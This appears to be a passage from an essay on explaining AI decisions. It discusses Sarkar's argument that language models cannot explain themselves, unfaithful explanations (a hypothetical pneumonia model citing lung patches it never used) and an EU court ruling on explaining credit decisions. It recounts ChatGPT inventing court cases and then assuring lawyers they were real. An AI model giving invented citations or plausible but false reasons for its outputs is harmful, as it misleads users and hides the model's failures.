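If people mainly need to check answers, perhaps an explanation doesn't have to describe the model. Sarkar (2024) argues for a version of this in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*. When a language model explains an earlier output, it runs again and predicts more text. According to Sarkar, the model has no access to the activations or weights that produced the earlier output, so the new text can't describe them. Sarkar calls such texts "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they appear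 to describe.

The claim that faithful self-explanation is theoretically impossible seems too strong. A language model that explains an answer in the same conversation can draw on activations it computed for the earlier text, so some information about how it chose the answer could reach the explanation. In the simulatability experiments, models' own explanations were also slightly more predictive than those of other models. Sarkar's weaker claim, that asking a model for an explanation doesn't give it a privileged view of itself, is still a sensible default for users.

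Sarkar illustrates the danger with the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT, which replied that the case was real and could be found in legal databases. They had asked for confirmation rather than an explanation, but the mistake is the same, since the second answer had no more authority than the first.

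Even so, Sarkar thinks these texts can be useful. Someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does, and an account of how the network wrote it would only confuse them. People's explanations of their own behaviour rarely mention neurons either. Sarkar proposes that a model asked to explain itself should first state that it can't, then offer arguments for and against its answer, to make users think rather than to reassure them. Sarkar does not test the disclaimer, and the supporting evidence comes from related research, such as an experiment in which people were better at judging logic when a system framed its explanations as questions.

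*From Plausible to Actionable* takes a similar position. It describes self-explanations as highly plausible, questionably faithful and potentially highly actionable, meaning that they can help people make better decisions and act on them. It suggests three uses:

- putting the results of more faithful but technical methods into words that non-experts can follow;
- giving a decision-maker arguments to weigh, such as the clinical evidence for and against each possible diagnosis, while the doctor makes the decision;
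- having several models argue for different views, so that a group considers more options before it settles on one.

This is an opinion paper and tests none of these uses. For the second use, it proposes experiments that compare people's decisions with and without explanations, and the used-car study is already close to such an experiment. Its results give little reason to expect that people will weigh a model's arguments critically just because a designer intends them to. A model that gives arguments for both sides might do better than one that only supports its own verdict, but this would need to be tested.

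### When the reason is false

One objection to both views is that a helpful but false explanation misleads people where it matters most. *From Plausible to Actionable* largely accepts this, stating that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon", and so treats actionability as an addition to faithfulness rather than a substitute. This fits awkwardly with the paper's suggestion that the value of these explanations doesn't lie in revealing how a model reached its conclusion.

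Suppose a hospital's model reports pneumonia whenever an x-ray comes from the machine in the intensive-care ward, because most patients there have pneumonia, but its explanation always mentions cloudy patches in the lungs. Most of these patients do have cloudy patches, so the false explanation does no harm. But when the ward sends an x-ray of a healthy lung, the model still reports pneumonia and mentions cloudy patches, and a tired doctor may well see patches that aren't there. A study that averaged over all patients could find the explanations helpful, because they do harm only in the few cases where the model is wrong.

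A defender can reply that the doctor should treat the explanation as an argument and look for the patches. If the doctor does, it hardly matters for this patient whether the patches influenced the model. This reply works when the reader has the evidence and the skill to judge the explanation. *From Plausible to Actionable* notes that technical language may convince a layperson when a doctor would notice the flaw.

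The case for treating explanations as arguments seems good for someone checking an answer, but it doesn't work for questions about the model itself. An engineer who reads a thousand of these explanations to decide whether the model is ready for another hospital will learn nothing about the x-ray machine. Sun warns that unfaithful explanations can hide the ways a model fails and give people unjustified confidence in its outputs. The case is also poor for a person who wants to contest a decision, since refuting an argument that played no part in the decision may not change it.

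### A refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what a person subject to an automated decision can demand. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked for the reasons, the credit company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received, including a score, indicated that her credit was very good.

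EU data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. The court held that this includes a right to a concise and intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, so that people can understand the decision well enough to challenge it. A company can't meet this requirement by sending only a complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step, and the complexity of the calculation doesn't excuse it from explaining the decision.

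The standard therefore requires an explanation to be both faithful and intelligible. A fluent sentence that gives a reason the system didn't use fails the "actually applied" requirement, even if people could act on it. Sarkar's arguments for and against an answer would also fail if a company offered them as the explanation. A printout of all the weights fails because it is unintelligible, and a list of 224 pixels or an unexplained formula in temporal logic would probably fail for the same reason.

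Even after the ruling, a formula could be good evidence for an official with expert help, though a poor explanation for the customer. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the company to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and other scores from the same calculation, so that she could check what the company told her. If a company objects that such material is a trade secret, it has to give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

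The court also suggested what might be enough for CK. The Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data about her would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual, and a short logical rule can supply one. Suppose a lender's rule is

refuse ↔ unpaid bills ∨ (recent move ∧ ¬steady income).

A lender refuses a loan to an applicant who has no unpaid bills but moved recently and has no steady income. The lender could write to her, "We refused because you moved recently and have no steady income. If either had been different, we would have accepted you." She can dispute this without knowing any logic, for example by proving that she moved three years ago.

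If a network made the decision and the lender extracted the rule from it afterwards, the rule can give different results from the network. The lender should therefore check the letter by running the network on the applicant's data with each of the two changes. If the network still rejects her application, the letter is wrong.
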